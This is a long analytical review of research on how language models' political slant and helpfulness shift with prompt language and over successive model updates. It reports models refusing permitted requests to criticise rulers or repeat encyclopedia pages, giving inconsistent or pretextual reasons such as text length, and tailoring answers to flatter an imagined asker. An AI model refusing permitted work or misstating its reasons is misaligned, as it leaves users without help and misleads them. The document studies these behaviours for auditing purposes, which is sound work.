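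The neutral point can shift even if the neutral texts stay the same. Suppose readers scored slant from −10 to +10. In one language, a model writes its supporting essays at +8, its opposing essays at −8 and its neutral texts at 0, exactly halfway. In another language, it hedges the opposing essays so heavily that they only reach −2. The halfway point is now +3, so neutral texts at 0 appear to lean against the policy, although they are just as balanced as in the first language. This could well have happened in the study, where models hedged their opposing texts more than their supporting ones by 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale, depending on the language.

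Three people checked the scores by rating neutral texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual texts matched the automatic scores only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.37. Two of them rated the English texts, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Ratings averaged by topic matched the automatic scores better, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. No one checked the scores for the other 12 languages.

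### How much language matters

Amayuelas and colleagues then split the variance of the neutral texts' scores by source:

| Source | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.02% |
| Language combined with topic | 6.42% |
| Topic alone | 3.13% |
| Language alone | 1.01% |
| Model alone | 0.04% |
| Model combined with language, topic or both | 1.39% |

The variance outside the first row, about 12% of the total, is systematic, meaning that it follows from the choice of model, language or topic. The two rows for language add up to 7.43% of the total, or 62% of the systematic variance. The two rows for the model add up to 1.43% of the total, or 12% of the systematic variance. This comparison is the basis for the paper's main claim, that language explains about five times as much systematic variance as the choice of model.

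The 88% comes mostly from how the prompts were worded. When the team removed randomness from the writing of the neutral texts for five of the models, the within-cell share fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. Measured as typical distances (the square roots of the variances), differences within a cell move a single text about 3.4 times as far as language does. A user who asks one question in Greek and another in English will therefore mostly see the effect of how each question was phrased.

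Averaging ten texts makes the effect of language easier to see. It cuts the within-cell share from 88% to 8.8%, and language then accounts for about 36% of the differences between cells.

The tiny share for the model alone doesn't mean that all models have the same politics, because comparing each model's neutral texts with its own essays removes much of what might distinguish one model from another. IssueBench provides better evidence of similarity because it uses the same labels for every model, and it also found that most models took similar stances.

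### Why one correction per language would fail

The neutral points do not show a model leaning the same way on every topic in a language such as Japanese. If it did, a developer could measure the lean and correct for it. In the table below, 0 is the average of all 16 languages on a topic, and a positive figure means that the neutral texts read more like the case for the policy.

| Topic | Arabic | English | Japanese | Portuguese | Chinese |
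|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.71 | +0.52 | −0.96 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Healthcare | −0.13 | −0.70 | +0.22 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| AI regulation | −0.11 | +0.01 | +0.49 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Public transport | +0.06 | −0.23 | +0.18 | −0.42 | +0.81 |

Japanese scores average about −0.05 over all 14 topics. Correcting for that would raise every Japanese score by 0.05, leaving democracy at −0.91 and pushing AI regulation further from the average. Across all the languages, a fixed correction for each language could remove only the variance due to language alone, about 14% of the language effect.

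A developer could instead correct each language on each topic, but that takes 224 separate corrections. Making them would also be unwise before knowing whether the differences persist in a new translation.

### One translation for every model

The language of the prompt affected the 11 models in similar ways. The average pattern of any ten models correlated with that of the eleventh at 0.61 on average, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. The separately trained models may have absorbed the same political differences from the world's languages, but the similarity could also come from the prompts, which were the same for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts' 1,770 short phrases once each, and an oddly worded phrase could have pushed all the models in the same direction.

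Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try to estimate its size. Their neutral prompts use five interchangeable expressions, such as "about", "regarding" and "with respect to". Swapping one for another moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. They argue that a new translation would have to matter substantially more than a change of synonym to explain the language effect.

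A wording change as small as "about" to "regarding" had nearly twice the effect of changing the model. Even if a new translation moved the scores only as much as one such swap, it could account for about a third of the variance between languages (0.163² ÷ 0.284² ≈ 0.33).

The swapped expressions are also the wrong ones for this purpose, because they are the same for every topic, while most of the language effect differs by topic. The names of the topics and subtopics are more likely to produce that pattern, but the team never varied the translations of those names.

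An automated audit found few outright errors in those names. Two independent sets of checks both flagged 124 of the 1,770 phrases, and none of those 124 was the name of a topic or policy. But a correct translation can still have the wrong connotations, as with the German terms for carbon tax and carbon price. The audit also flagged 29 of the 225 translations of words such as "supporting", "opposing" and "about" as possibly leaning the wrong way, and nobody has finished reviewing them.

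If the differences between languages came from culture, they might resemble the differences in speakers' values. The team compared the neutral points with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries, and found no significant match on any of the 11 topics they could test. With only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a real link. Still, the most similar pairs of languages were Spanish with Russian and German with Portuguese, and neither pair suggests an obvious cultural explanation.

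The study shows convincingly that results from English prompts don't hold for translated ones. It doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from the languages and how much from this particular set of phrases.

### Unequal help in every language

The team also tested even-handedness, using Anthropic's criteria and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge compared 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing texts and marked 14.5% as uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest rates, with 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed, compared with more than 82% for each of the other 11 topics. When a pair was uneven, the supporting side got better help about 11 times as often as the opposing side.

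Amayuelas and colleagues write that switching models doesn't remove this problem. Their own figures suggest that it often would:

| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 98.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 69.2% |

All the models did worst on the same three topics, but Mistral Large's help was far less unequal than Aya Expanse's.

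Before choosing Gemini 3 Flash, the team tried three judges on the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini rated 85.9% of the pairs as even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%, so Gemini found about five times as many uneven pairs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own texts 12.9 points more favourably than the other two judges did.

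The researchers reviewed 12 of the 258 pairs that Gemini had marked as favouring the supporting side and GPT-5.4 mini had passed. They agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of these, the model had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. This supports the choice of Gemini, but the sample was small and the researchers did the review themselves, so the overall rate of 14.5% is uncertain. The list of worst topics is more reliable, because all three judges agreed on those topics and on which side got more help.

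The prompts on climate change need fixing, though. Two of the five sentence templates insert only the name of the topic, so the opposing prompts include requests for a report "opposing climate change". Most people would read that as a request to support environmental policies. The gender prompts are clearer, but they ask for an editorial opposing "gender equality policies", a phrase that many conservatives wouldn't use for what they oppose. The test would be fairer if each side's requests used the words of its supporters.

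### Does a test in American English carry over?

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had begun by testing for bias in US English and was testing other settings. It reported that in early results the primary axes of bias were "consistent across regions", which suggested that its framework would work globally, but it published no regional figures.

If OpenAI means that the same kinds of bias occur everywhere, *Clash of Languages* gives that claim some support. Models hedged opposing texts more than supporting ones in all 16 languages. But the gap varied about fourfold between languages, and English and German were well above average. An audit in English alone would have overstated the gap for most other languages.

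A model can also show the same kinds of bias in two languages but slant differently in each. For example, its coverage of immigration might favour one side in English and the other in Turkish. The neutral points of GPT-5.4 mini, the only OpenAI model in the study, varied with language about as much as the average model's. OpenAI also drew many of its 100 topics from American party platforms, so even a perfect translation of its questions would miss issues that matter mainly elsewhere. To support its claim, OpenAI would need to publish scores by language and topic, including local topics.

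### When the question is about two countries

The language of a question about an international dispute is politically sensitive, since each side often has its own language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on such disputes in both sides' languages, for example on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkish. The design is sensible, but it uses machine translation for both the questions and the answers, so errors could enter at both steps.

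In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) invented scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the two countries and left everything else the same. Seven open models classified the act legally, rated its severity and argued each country's case. Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 0 to 15 how differently a model treated the two versions.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also used fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as controls. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B. Bias in the judge toward particular countries doesn't seem to explain this, because hiding the names from it changed the scores only slightly.

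For some models, much of the unevenness arose because they refused the task or rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries. This isn't necessarily favouritism, because a model trained on news about the war in Ukraine may treat a Russian invasion of Ukraine as more plausible than the reverse, even in a scenario set in the future. The separate scores for pairs in which the model accepted both scenarios are better evidence of political bias.

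The developer's country may matter as well as the countries a question is about. Buyl and colleagues, cited in *Clash of Languages*, prompted models in six languages and found ideological differences both between developers' regions and between prompt languages. *Clash of Languages* found only tiny differences between models, but the two results are compatible because its neutral point can't detect a lean that runs through everything a model writes. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger can separate the two influences because they put questions about American and Chinese issues to models from both countries, in both English and Chinese.

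### Criticising rulers

Political bias can also favour whoever holds power. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The requests covered five places that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

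The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. All the prompts were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so translation and the user's apparent location don't explain the gap. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer criticising the King of Thailand and cited the country's law against insulting the monarchy.

The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable. Some models cited a rule against criticising named leaders and then readily criticised Donald Trump or King Charles III.

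The models don't seem to favor repressive governments. They were more likely to recommend supporting permissive ones, and when they advised against protesting in restrictive places, they often cited danger to the protester. That may be good advice for someone in Bangkok, and a flyer request that mentions a protest in Thailand could well come from there. The limerick prompts are a better test of political deference because they don't mention a protest. Reporting refusal rates for flyers and limericks separately would show how much of the gap comes from concern for safety.

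Models appear to describe some governments more favorably when asked in the local language. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace this to state-coordinated media in training text. Across six studies, they find such media in public training collections, train models on it, audit commercial models, and compare countries.

*State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the team's Good Authority article for a general audience, describes a version of the comparison with GPT-5.5. It compares answers about the politics of 38 countries in each country's own language with answers in English. The less free a country's media, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than the English one.

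The training experiments provide more than correlational evidence because they change the training text directly. The comparison across countries is more ambiguous. The team chose countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, which ties each language to one country's media but also makes the language a strong clue to where the user lives. GPT-5.5 might be repeating what it learned from Vietnamese state media, or it might be answering cautiously because it infers that the user is in Vietnam. Asking in Vietnamese as a user who says they live in Paris would help separate these explanations.

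### Worse answers for Spanish-speaking voters

A model may also just be worse in some languages. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested this in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states, in English and in Spanish, with web search on.

Across the models, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%. The team asked each question only once, so GPT-5.5's small drop could be due to chance. The overall gap is much less likely to be due to chance because it is based on 900 answers in each language.

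About two thirds of the decline came from incomplete or unclear answers. An answer might explain how to vote by mail but leave out the deadline. The share of outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Web search may be part of the reason, since fewer than one in ten Spanish answers that cited no source were complete.

The gap nearly disappeared when the questions contained false or misleading claims about elections, which the models refuted in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. News outlets have debunked many of these claims at length, while a recent change to Arizona's deadlines may appear on only a few official pages. How well a model refutes famous falsehoods is therefore a poor measure of how well it informs voters in another language.

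An answer that omits a deadline doesn't favour a party, so the omission isn't political bias in itself. It could still affect an election if the voters who get worse answers tend to support one side. Gaps in knowledge between languages also complicate multilingual audits, because a model with less knowledge in a language may give vaguer answers, and a judge could mistake vagueness for neutrality.

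### When answers should differ

Some differences between languages are desirable. A user who asks in Swedish how a carbon tax works will probably want Swedish examples and prices in kronor. Amayuelas and colleagues note that a text about public transport may mention different institutions in Portuguese and in Chinese. They argue that such differences don't fully explain their results, because they compare each neutral text with essays in the same language. But local facts can also make one side's case easier to write, so the comparison doesn't entirely remove their effect.

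A bilingual reader comparing a model's answers about the Aegean islands would have no reason to complain if the Greek answer began with the Greek government's position and the Turkish answer with the Turkish government's, as long as both explained the two positions fairly. But she could fairly object if the answers disagreed about what a treaty says, or if only one of them mentioned the other side's best argument. Similarly, a Spanish speaker in Texas should get the same voting deadlines as her English-speaking neighbour, because they vote under the same rules.

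Values are harder, because most people in one country may support a policy that most people in another oppose. A developer could let the answers follow local opinion, which Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, or keep them the same everywhere, which they call uniform neutrality. Following local opinion is risky where the government controls the media, because what appears to be local opinion may be the government's message. If answers do adapt, they should adapt to the user's country, which often can't be inferred from the language, since a Spanish speaker could be in Spain, Mexico or the United States.

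### Separating wording, training text and user

To settle the matter, a study would need to vary the translation, the language and the country separately. It could use prompts in English, Spanish, German and Turkish. In each language, some users would mention in passing that they live in the United States, Mexico, Germany or Turkey, and others would mention no country. Many of the unusual combinations are realistic, such as a Turkish speaker in Germany.

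The study would cover 40 issues. Twenty, such as a carbon tax, would be common to all four countries, and researchers from each country would choose five local ones. Every issue would need five versions in each language. Translators working independently would produce three, and native speakers would write the other two in their own words after seeing only a short description of what the user wants. With supporting, opposing and neutral requests, this makes 4 × 5 × 40 × 5 × 3 = 12,000 prompts per model. Eight models would produce 96,000 texts, about 30% more than in *Clash of Languages*.

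| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Versions in the same language differ about as much as the languages do | Wording |
| The gap between languages closes when all users mention the same country | The inferred user |
| The gap remains across all versions and with the same country mentioned | Training text in that language |

The last explanation would need one more check, since a model could also be weaker in one language. Auditors could ask it fifty factual questions about each country in all four languages, then see whether the political gaps are largest where its answers are least accurate.

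In each language, three left-leaning and three right-leaning native speakers would rate 300 of the texts for slant, without translating them. At three minutes per text, the 7,200 ratings would take about 360 hours. The sample should include supporting essays, opposing essays and neutral texts, so that researchers can see which kind changes between languages. If the slant of the neutral texts stays the same and only the opposing essays become weaker, the developer should work on the model's unequal help with essays in that language, without changing the neutral answers.

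## Repeated audits across time and model updates

An audit describes a system only as it was when tested. Developers replace their models every few months and can rewrite a system prompt overnight. In a longitudinal audit, researchers repeat the same questions at set intervals to detect such changes. These audits have found that answers change, sometimes without any announcement, but their results conflict on whether political bias is growing or shrinking.

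### Two ways to study change

Researchers can compare releases after the fact by questioning every version that a company still offers. If they do this in the same week, with the same prompts and the same judge, any difference beyond chance comes from the models. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) recommends requesting each model by its dated name, because a general name can point to different versions over time. Kirgis and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that a ChatGPT-5 model's behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months while its name stayed the same.

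Researchers cannot repeat an audit on a model that its company has withdrawn. Timoneda collected conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and to the first request for a direct answer. After a second request, it took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Nobody can check or extend those figures, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

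Comparing releases also misses changes to the service around the model. Suppose a company edits its chatbot's system prompt in October so that the chatbot avoids questions about the election, then reverses the edit in November. A researcher who compares releases in December will not detect either edit.

The other method is to question a live service at intervals, which can catch an edit like that one. But the researcher has to start before the change and choose questions that would reveal it. The results are also harder to explain, because the model, the search results, the news and the researcher's own software can all change between rounds of questions.

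### Why nobody can recover past answers

A historian who wanted to reproduce what ChatGPT told voters about a carbon tax on 1 October would need the exact model, the system prompt, any filters on the questions and answers, the web pages that the search tool found that day, and whatever the chatbot had stored about the user. Even then, the answer could differ by chance. The company may have logs, but they cover only questions that people asked.

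Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, sum up the difficulty with the acronym DEEP. Language models are dynamic (they keep changing), ephemeral (many answers vanish when the user closes the page), embedded in larger software systems, and personalised. They conclude that someone has to record the answers as they appear, or researchers won't be able to study later whether those answers affected an election.

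### The 2024 election study

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had no internet access, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The team also tested versions of these three that it had connected to a search tool, and a Perplexity model with built-in web search.

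The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They added 32 questions from standard tests of maths, medicine and general knowledge. The resulting archive holds more than 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's article *Peering inside political AI*.

The questions fall into three groups, which help to narrow down the cause of a change:

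| Group | Questions | Example | What a change in the answers suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 158 | What was the debate around healthcare before 2024? | The model or its safeguards changed |
| Exogenous | 415 | Which candidate do voters think will handle the economy best? | The model changed, or the campaign did |
| Baseline | 32 | A school maths problem | The whole system changed, and not just its handling of elections |

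Events in the campaign should not cause an overnight change in a model's account of healthcare politics before 2024. If the model has no internet access, its answers about the campaign should also stay the same until the developer changes something.

### Measuring drift with embeddings

The team couldn't read 16 million answers, so they used software to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each model and prompt, the team averaged the embeddings over the whole period and measured the cosine distance between each day's answer and that average. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

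Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only two numbers, and a model's answer has the embedding (1, 0) for 80 days and (0.8, 0.6) for the next 20. The average embedding is (0.96, 0.12). The cosine distance from this average is about 0.01 for the first 80 days and 0.13 afterwards, which appears on a graph as a clear step.

But the method can miss a change that happens halfway through the study. If the model switches after 50 days instead, the average lies halfway between the two answers. Both are 0.05 away from it, so the graph stays flat even though every answer has changed. In the 113-day study, the method could miss a switch around 17 September. Measuring each day's distance from the first week's answers would avoid this, and anyone could redo the analysis this way using the team's public archive.

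### What changed, and what might explain it

Cen and colleagues report both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts, with the clearest shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The 2 October shift appeared only in GPT-4o, at the time OpenAI replaced the version behind that name, so the method can evidently detect a real update.

The other two have no known explanation. The shift on 3 September is especially odd because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, and competing companies rarely update their models on the same day. The team had also requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a dated version, which makes an update less likely. Something may have changed in the team's own software, since they switched to a new Perplexity model that day. Cen and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, and it would have to account for why Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no shift.

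The team could have settled the matter by also running an open model as a control on its own computers, where no company could update it. A shift in that model's answers would have pointed to the team's software as the cause.

The answers also varied slightly from day to day with no lasting shift, even in models without internet access. The team had set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. This doesn't guarantee identical answers, partly because servers process questions in batches and tiny rounding differences between batches can change a word. Auditors need to measure this variation before they conclude that a model has drifted.

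Budget limits also complicated the results, because the team cut every answer off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Some of the models with web search used up the limit by restating the question, which made their answers look artificially alike. When GPT-4o with web search shifted again in mid-October, the number of incomplete answers also rose.

An embedding also can't show whether a change has any political direction. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers typically stated that it wasn't possible to predict vote shares. Afterwards they typically included an apology and stated that the model couldn't predict them. The change lasted but had no obvious political content. A change on 24 September looks slightly more political. When predicting opinion of Kamala Harris, the same model replaced mentions of her "net unfavorable rating" with "the challenges she faces in public perception".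 Researchers would have to score the archived answers for slant to find out whether such changes add up to a political lean.

### What the models implied about the candidates

Cen and colleagues also asked models which candidate each of 27 traits best described. The models linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt" but also "charismatic", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". They declined to choose more than 40% of the time for every trait. After the Democrats nominated Harris on 5 August, Joe Biden's share of the scores fell on nearly every trait. Most of what he lost went to Harris on "charismatic" and "likable", and to Trump on "competent" and "trustworthy". The comparison can't show that the nomination caused these shifts, and it covers only two weeks before the nomination.

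Most models wouldn't predict the winner, so the team inferred a prediction from their answers to questions about exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of Harris voters, 30% of Trump voters and 50% of all voters will call climate change important. If h is Harris's share of the vote, then 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.5, which gives h = 0.4, or an implied vote share of 40% for Harris.

The implied predictions depended on the question. GPT-4o's answers about education, immigration and climate change implied an electorate closer to Harris's voters, while its answers about how well the federal government works implied one closer to Trump's. On some questions, no mixture of the groups could produce the figure GPT-4o gave for all voters. These results are better evidence that the model's answers are inconsistent than that it contains a hidden forecast.

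### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals. It covers 421 topics, 401 based on the Pew Research Center's research topics and 20 on subjects that China censors heavily. The team matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and kept the version of each page fixed. Every two weeks, the system sends each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model with the instruction "repeat after me". It also sends the pages to a separate OpenAI filter that flags harmful text.

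Language models sometimes refuse to repeat an encyclopedia article, though this should be an easy request. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, with the other systems in between. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics in either language. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, with Biden first and Trump second.

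The fall in the refusal rate from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 matches OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI loosened its treatment of political subjects. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 did so in 5.2%. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. The evidence is weak even though length may sometimes be a pretext. GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs but complied more than 380 times when asked to repeat something longer.

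The system counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of a list of phrases, such as "I can't repeat". The team had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5, which more often offers a summary or leaves out part of the text. With the old list, the audit would have recorded a fall in refusals when only their wording had changed.

A falling refusal rate can hide a rise in slant. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan. In April, it replied with a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". This reply doesn't count as a refusal, although a reader would learn less from it than from an open refusal.

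### The jumps on Israel and abortion

In AI Watchman's data, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, when news about Gaza was heavy. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later. Texas legislators passed a bill restricting abortion medication on 3 September.

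These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the jump on Israel involved a net change of no more than four pages. The jump on GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". If pages that changed were equally likely to switch towards or away from refusal, four would all switch in the observed direction one time in 16, and two would do so one time in four. The team also noticed these jumps while watching hundreds of topics on several systems, so they had many opportunities to see a jump that arose by chance.

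Dai and colleagues therefore sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times, and the control page, "Skilled worker", never. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, after never refusing it before. If the refusal rate had been 75% all along, the chance of even three earlier waves without a refusal would have been less than 2%, so a real change on GPT-4.1 is likely. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5, whose rate returned to normal a week later according to Metaxa and Engler, and for Israel, where the team reports no such repeats.

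### Why timing alone doesn't show cause

Even a real change in refusals that coincides with a political event may be unrelated to it. AI Watchman follows subjects of public concern, which are often in the news. If a topic has a major news story in half of all weeks, about half of the unrelated changes will coincide with one by chance. Anyone who looks for a story after finding a change will usually find something.

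A single company policy doesn't explain the changes well, because GPT-4.1 became more restrictive about Israel but GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate filter did not. OpenAI may have changed only GPT-4.1, or an unrelated update may have affected a few borderline pages. Dai and colleagues say they can't tie the changes to outside pressure.

A stronger test would choose the events in advance. Before a court ruling or a vote in a legislature, researchers could publish the date, the pages they expect the model to refuse more often, and a set of control pages. They would then compare how refusals changed on the two sets, and repeat this for perhaps 30 events. If refusals rose on the named pages much more often than on the controls, news events would be a plausible cause. Proving that a company acted deliberately would still require evidence from inside the company.

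### How much a chatbot changes in a month

More recent evidence suggests that most chatbots change little between releases. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to score presidential actions and possible reforms in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers calculated the average difference between scores from the same day, then between scores from days increasingly far apart. The same-day differences served as a baseline to distinguish drift from ordinary randomness.

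On average, most chatbots' scores for the same presidential action differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more when taken 25 days apart than when taken one day apart. Mistral's average difference grew from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. Switching to another chatbot generally changed a score more than waiting a month. But some individual scores changed a lot. For a quarter of the actions, scores taken 25 days apart differed by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points.

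Few earlier studies of drift included such a baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes one partial exception, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. A change between versions is evidence of drift only if it exceeds that level.

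### Is the left lean growing or shrinking?

Studies of successive model releases have found different trends. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write a short essay on each statement of the Political Compass Test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each essay agreed with the statement. They conclude that later models from most developers are further left and more liberal. Meta's models, for example, moved left on the economic scale, from −2.0 for Llama 2 to −4.6 for Llama 3 and −6.4 for Llama 4.

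OpenAI's models don't move steadily in one political direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −3.0, GPT-4 −0.6, GPT-4o −0.4 and GPT-5 mini −6.2. The apparent jump to the left therefore depends on one small model, which the team also had to run at a higher temperature than the others. Google's models moved towards the centre and then back to the left, from −6.6 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to −1.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and −5.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

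The results for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet need checking because their coordinates are identical, 0.4 on the economic scale and 2.4 on the social one. This could be a copying error, or the score the test gives when a model takes no side in any essay. In either case, the coordinates would not describe the models' politics.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also measured how far each model would move from its default. They told it to write as someone from each of eight extreme positions, such as an authoritarian of the economic left, and calculated what share of the compass its essays covered. They call this area the model's Overton window, after the political science term for the range of ideas a society considers acceptable. The windows of OpenAI's models grew with every release, from 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 63% for GPT-5 mini, and Llama's grew from 2% to 51%. An older comparison, *Is GPT-4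 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), similarly found that GPT-4 reached the correct quadrant in all four political roles, while GPT-3.5 did so in only one. A newer model can therefore lean further left by default and still argue more readily for the right when asked.

Other studies found movement to the right. Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *“Turning right”?*, gave the Political Compass Test to versions of ChatGPT more than 3,000 times. All versions stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but newer ones had moved to the right. The shift was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance, but with thousands of tests even a small shift can be significant. The comparison included a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*. The researchers are quoted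 in PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* as saying that they couldn't isolate every outside influence.

Aksoy and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and also found the newer models less left-leaning. *Changing Tunes*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks using 200 political questions. The models' answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became more hedged over time.

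More hedging could by itself shift a model's average score to the right. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers lean left, 40 are balanced and 10 lean right. A year later, 30 lean left, 60 are balanced and 10 lean right. Left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 40 and now do so by only 20, so the average has moved to the right, but the model gives no more right-leaning answers than before. Reporting the three kinds of answer separately would show whether this is happening.

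### Consistency scores rise and fall

Phan and colleagues retrospectively scored older model releases on their two consistency measures, one for matching rhetoric and one for helpfulness. They used the same prompts for every release.

| Release | Average | Helpfulness Consistency | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% | 72.3% | 31.9% |
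| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 76.3% | 38.0% |

GPT-5.2 lost nearly all of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o in average score, and GPT-5.5 recovered more than half of that loss. But more than four fifths of the fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from the helpfulness score, which doesn't compare the two sides, so GPT-5.2 may have hedged more with everyone. The sentiment score, which does compare the two sides, changed much less.

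Averages for other developers' models changed in different ways, so there is no industry-wide trend. Claude's average rose from 36.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 51.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini's fell from 62.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok's rose from 50.5% for Grok 4 to 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 48.4% for Grok 4.3.

### How much comes from the instrument

Studies have placed GPT-3.5 at different points on the political compass. In earlier research reviewed by Röttger and colleagues, Motoki and colleagues placed it at about (−4, −4), and Fujimoto and Kazuhiro at about (−3, −5). Different versions of GPT-3.5 may explain some of this gap, but in Röttger and colleagues' own tests, rewording the instruction alone moved the score by more than the gap between the two studies. An apparent trend across separate studies could easily result from differences in wording.

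Measured consistency also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.5's average consistency is 57.2% when it judges itself and 46.2% when DeepSeek V4 Pro is the judge. This 11-point gap is equal to most of the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, so an audit that changed judges between the two releases could have missed almost all of the rise.

A new release may also differ in how it adjusts its answers to the person who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that questionnaire scores partly reflect models adjusting their answers to suit an imagined researcher. If a developer trains a model to flatter users less, the model's score could move towards the centre or away from it while its answers to ordinary users stay the same. Each round of an audit should therefore include progressive, conservative and apolitical askers.

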